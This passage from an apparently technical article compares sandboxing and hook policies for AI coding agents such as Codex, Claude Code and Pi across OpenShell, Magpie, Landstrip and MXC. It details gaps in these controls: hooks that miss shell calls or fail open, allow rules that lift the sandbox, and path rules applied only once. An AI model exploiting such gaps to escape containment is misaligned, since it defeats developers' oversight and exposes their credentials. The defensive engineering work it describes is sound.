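The default policy was less portable. As of May 2026, NVIDIA's *Supported Agents* listed full coverage for Claude Code and Copilot but only partial coverage for OpenCode, whose users had to add a host and the locations of its programs. Codex had no coverage, so its users had to write a policy that named OpenAI's hosts and Codex's programs.

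Installing Codex for the user was much easier for NVIDIA than defining what Codex should be allowed to do. The separate investigations of Cursor and Gemini CLI also involved defining what each agent should be allowed to do. A shared container doesn't remove that work unless someone maintains a policy for each agent.

NVIDIA describes OpenShell as an early preview. In March, according to *NVIDIA OpenShell*, the project's description called it alpha software in "single-player mode", so it may not be ready for companies with many users.

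### One command protocol for three agents

Willison's prototypes use another division. The agent runs on the developer's Mac as usual, but its commands run in a separate Linux sandbox. With the agent Pi, this works as follows:

1. The user starts a sandbox server and shares the project folder with it. The sandbox can't access any other folder on the Mac.
2. The user starts Pi with its built-in tools turned off. An extension provides replacements that send commands and file operations to the server.
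3. The server runs each command in Linux and returns the result to Pi.
4. If a command needs the network, it has to use a proxy that allows only the user's chosen hosts. The proxy can also add credentials to requests without revealing them to the agent.

Willison published three sandboxes, one built on an emulator, one on Apple's container software and one on a virtual machine. All three use the same protocol, so a user can switch sandboxes without changing the agent's integration. Claude Code and Codex also work with them, but need more setup than Pi.

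The second step is essential because an agent's original file-editing tool would otherwise still work directly on the Mac, outside the sandbox. Every agent can use the same sandbox, but someone has to find and redirect each agent's tools.

Willison preferred to run only the agent's commands in the sandbox, because an agent inside it might modify itself or its immediate environment. But the commands then lose access to the Mac's own tools, which was one of OpenAI's objections to a virtual machine for Codex. In the simplest prototype, the commands run in a small version of Linux on an emulated 32-bit processor.

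### One limit in two formats

Even if two agents can enforce the same limit, their settings may not express it in the same way. Suppose a team wants commands to read the project but not the rest of the developer's home directory. In Magpie's settings for Claude Code, the main part of the rule is:

```json
"denyRead": ["~/"],
"allowRead": ["."]
```

The first line blocks the home directory, and the second restores access to the project. Magpie also restores access to ten other paths so that git, signing tools and package managers can work.

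For Codex, Magpie describes the equivalent set-up as workspace-write mode with the network off, along with Codex's own command rules. The file setting is:

```toml
sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"
```

This setting limits writing but not reading, so a command could still print a private key from the home directory. To keep the original rule's limit on reading, the team would need one of Codex's permission profiles.

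Exceptions to the sandbox also have to be translated between agents. Magpie runs the GitHub program `gh` outside Claude Code's sandbox because `gh` can't log in from inside it. Separate permission rules still require approval before `gh` changes anything. In Codex, an allow rule lets a command run both outside the sandbox and without approval, so copying the `gh` exclusion as an allow rule would also remove those prompts. Codex users would need rules that require a prompt for the `gh` commands that make changes.

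Even for the same agent, a policy may need to change with the operating system or the agent's version. On macOS, Claude Code users can list the Unix sockets that a sandboxed command may use. This list has no effect on Linux, so Magpie has to allow all sockets there and hide the dangerous ones separately. Magpie's setup check also fails if Claude Code is older than a minimum version, because the policy relies on how newer versions behave.

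#### A shared policy format

Landstrip avoids some of this work by reading policies in the format of Anthropic's sandbox runtime. It can start any command on Linux, macOS or Windows, and it includes extensions for Pi and OpenCode. But it supports only part of the format, and what that part can do depends on the operating system.

One of Landstrip's sample policies lets a command write in the project and in a directory used by Rust's package manager. It blocks reading in `~/.ssh`, except for `~/.ssh/config`. The policy relies on commands being able to read everything else by default. On Windows, however, an AppContainer starts with almost no access, so Landstrip requires users to list the paths that a command may read, which means identifying all the compilers and libraries it needs.

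The same file rule can also block different files depending on when the sandbox applies it. Under Seatbelt, the kernel checks a path against the policy each time a process tries to use that path. An early version of Landstrip for Linux expanded path patterns only once, before the command started, so a rule blocking every `.env` file might miss one that appeared later.

Network limits were harder to preserve on Windows. Landstrip could allow or block the network for an AppContainer, but limiting it to particular hosts or ports would have required administrator rights. One version rejected policies that set such limits instead of ignoring the rules it couldn't enforce. This stopped the command from running, but it kept users from wrongly believing that the host list worked. Later versions can also run commands as a restricted Windows user, an approach similar to Codex's elevated sandbox.

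After MXC's release, a developer who builds on OpenShell asked why companies kept writing their own sandboxes instead of agreeing on a common policy model. Another replied that MXC has to support several operating systems, which OpenShell doesn't do to the same extent. A common format would save developers from learning different names for the same setting, but it couldn't make each system enforce the same limits. Willison made a similar point about MXC, calling this the usual difficulty with putting one layer over different technologies.

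### Moving a hook to another harness

A hook can run the same test in any harness. For example, a program that checks whether git is on a release branch doesn't depend on which model issued the push. But the harness determines when the hook runs, what information it receives and what its result means.

In Claude Code, a team can allow all shell commands and rely on a hook to reject a few. The same setup would have been unsafe in Codex in May 2026, when its hooks missed some shell calls. Because Codex's allow rules also lift the sandbox, a missed command could have run with the developer's full access.

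The input names have to match too. If a hook looks for the command or the working directory under a name the new harness doesn't use, it may find nothing to check, and a badly written hook might then let the call continue.

The answers a hook returns can cause a similar failure. Both harnesses let a hook block a call, but in May Codex didn't yet support the answer `ask`, so a hook meant to ask a person for approval would have let the command run without it.

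Apache Magpie handles these differences by keeping common rules and packaging them separately for each agent. In its Claude Code set-up, one hook runs before a tool call and warns about attempts to bypass the sandbox, and another runs afterwards and explains sandbox errors. Both depend on how Claude Code's sandbox behaves. Pi gets a package with an action guard, permission rules and a sandbox for shell commands. Goose gets a guard hook and the common deny rules, and the sandbox runtime encloses its whole process. The Codex adapter uses Codex's built-in policies and rules.

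This arrangement lets Magpie use the same rule in every harness, such as one that forbids an agent from reading cloud credentials. But its developers still have to maintain and test the code that applies the rule in each harness, and check it again when a harness changes.

### What developers can reuse

The published cases suggest that developers can reuse the isolation mechanism more easily than the rules and the connections to the harness:

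| Part of the protection | What another agent needs | Published case |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation around a whole process | Carries over unchanged | Anthropic's runtime can enclose Claude Code or Goose |
| Container image | Carries over unchanged | OpenShell starts Claude Code and Codex from the same image |
| Protocol for running commands | Carries over unchanged | Willison's three sandboxes accept commands from three agents |
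| Access to files | Translation | Landstrip needs a list of readable paths on Windows |
| Approved hosts | Translation | MXC needs a proxy to limit hosts on macOS |
| Access that the agent itself needs | Translation, with new hosts and program paths | OpenShell had no default policy for Codex |
| Connection between tools and sandbox | Rebuilding for each harness | Pi needs replacement tools to use Willison's sandboxes |
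| Handling of blocked actions | Rebuilding for each harness | OpenAI had to teach Codex to recognise MXC's refusals |
| Hooks and guards | Rebuilding the part that communicates with the harness | Apache Magpie packages its guards separately for Pi and Goose |
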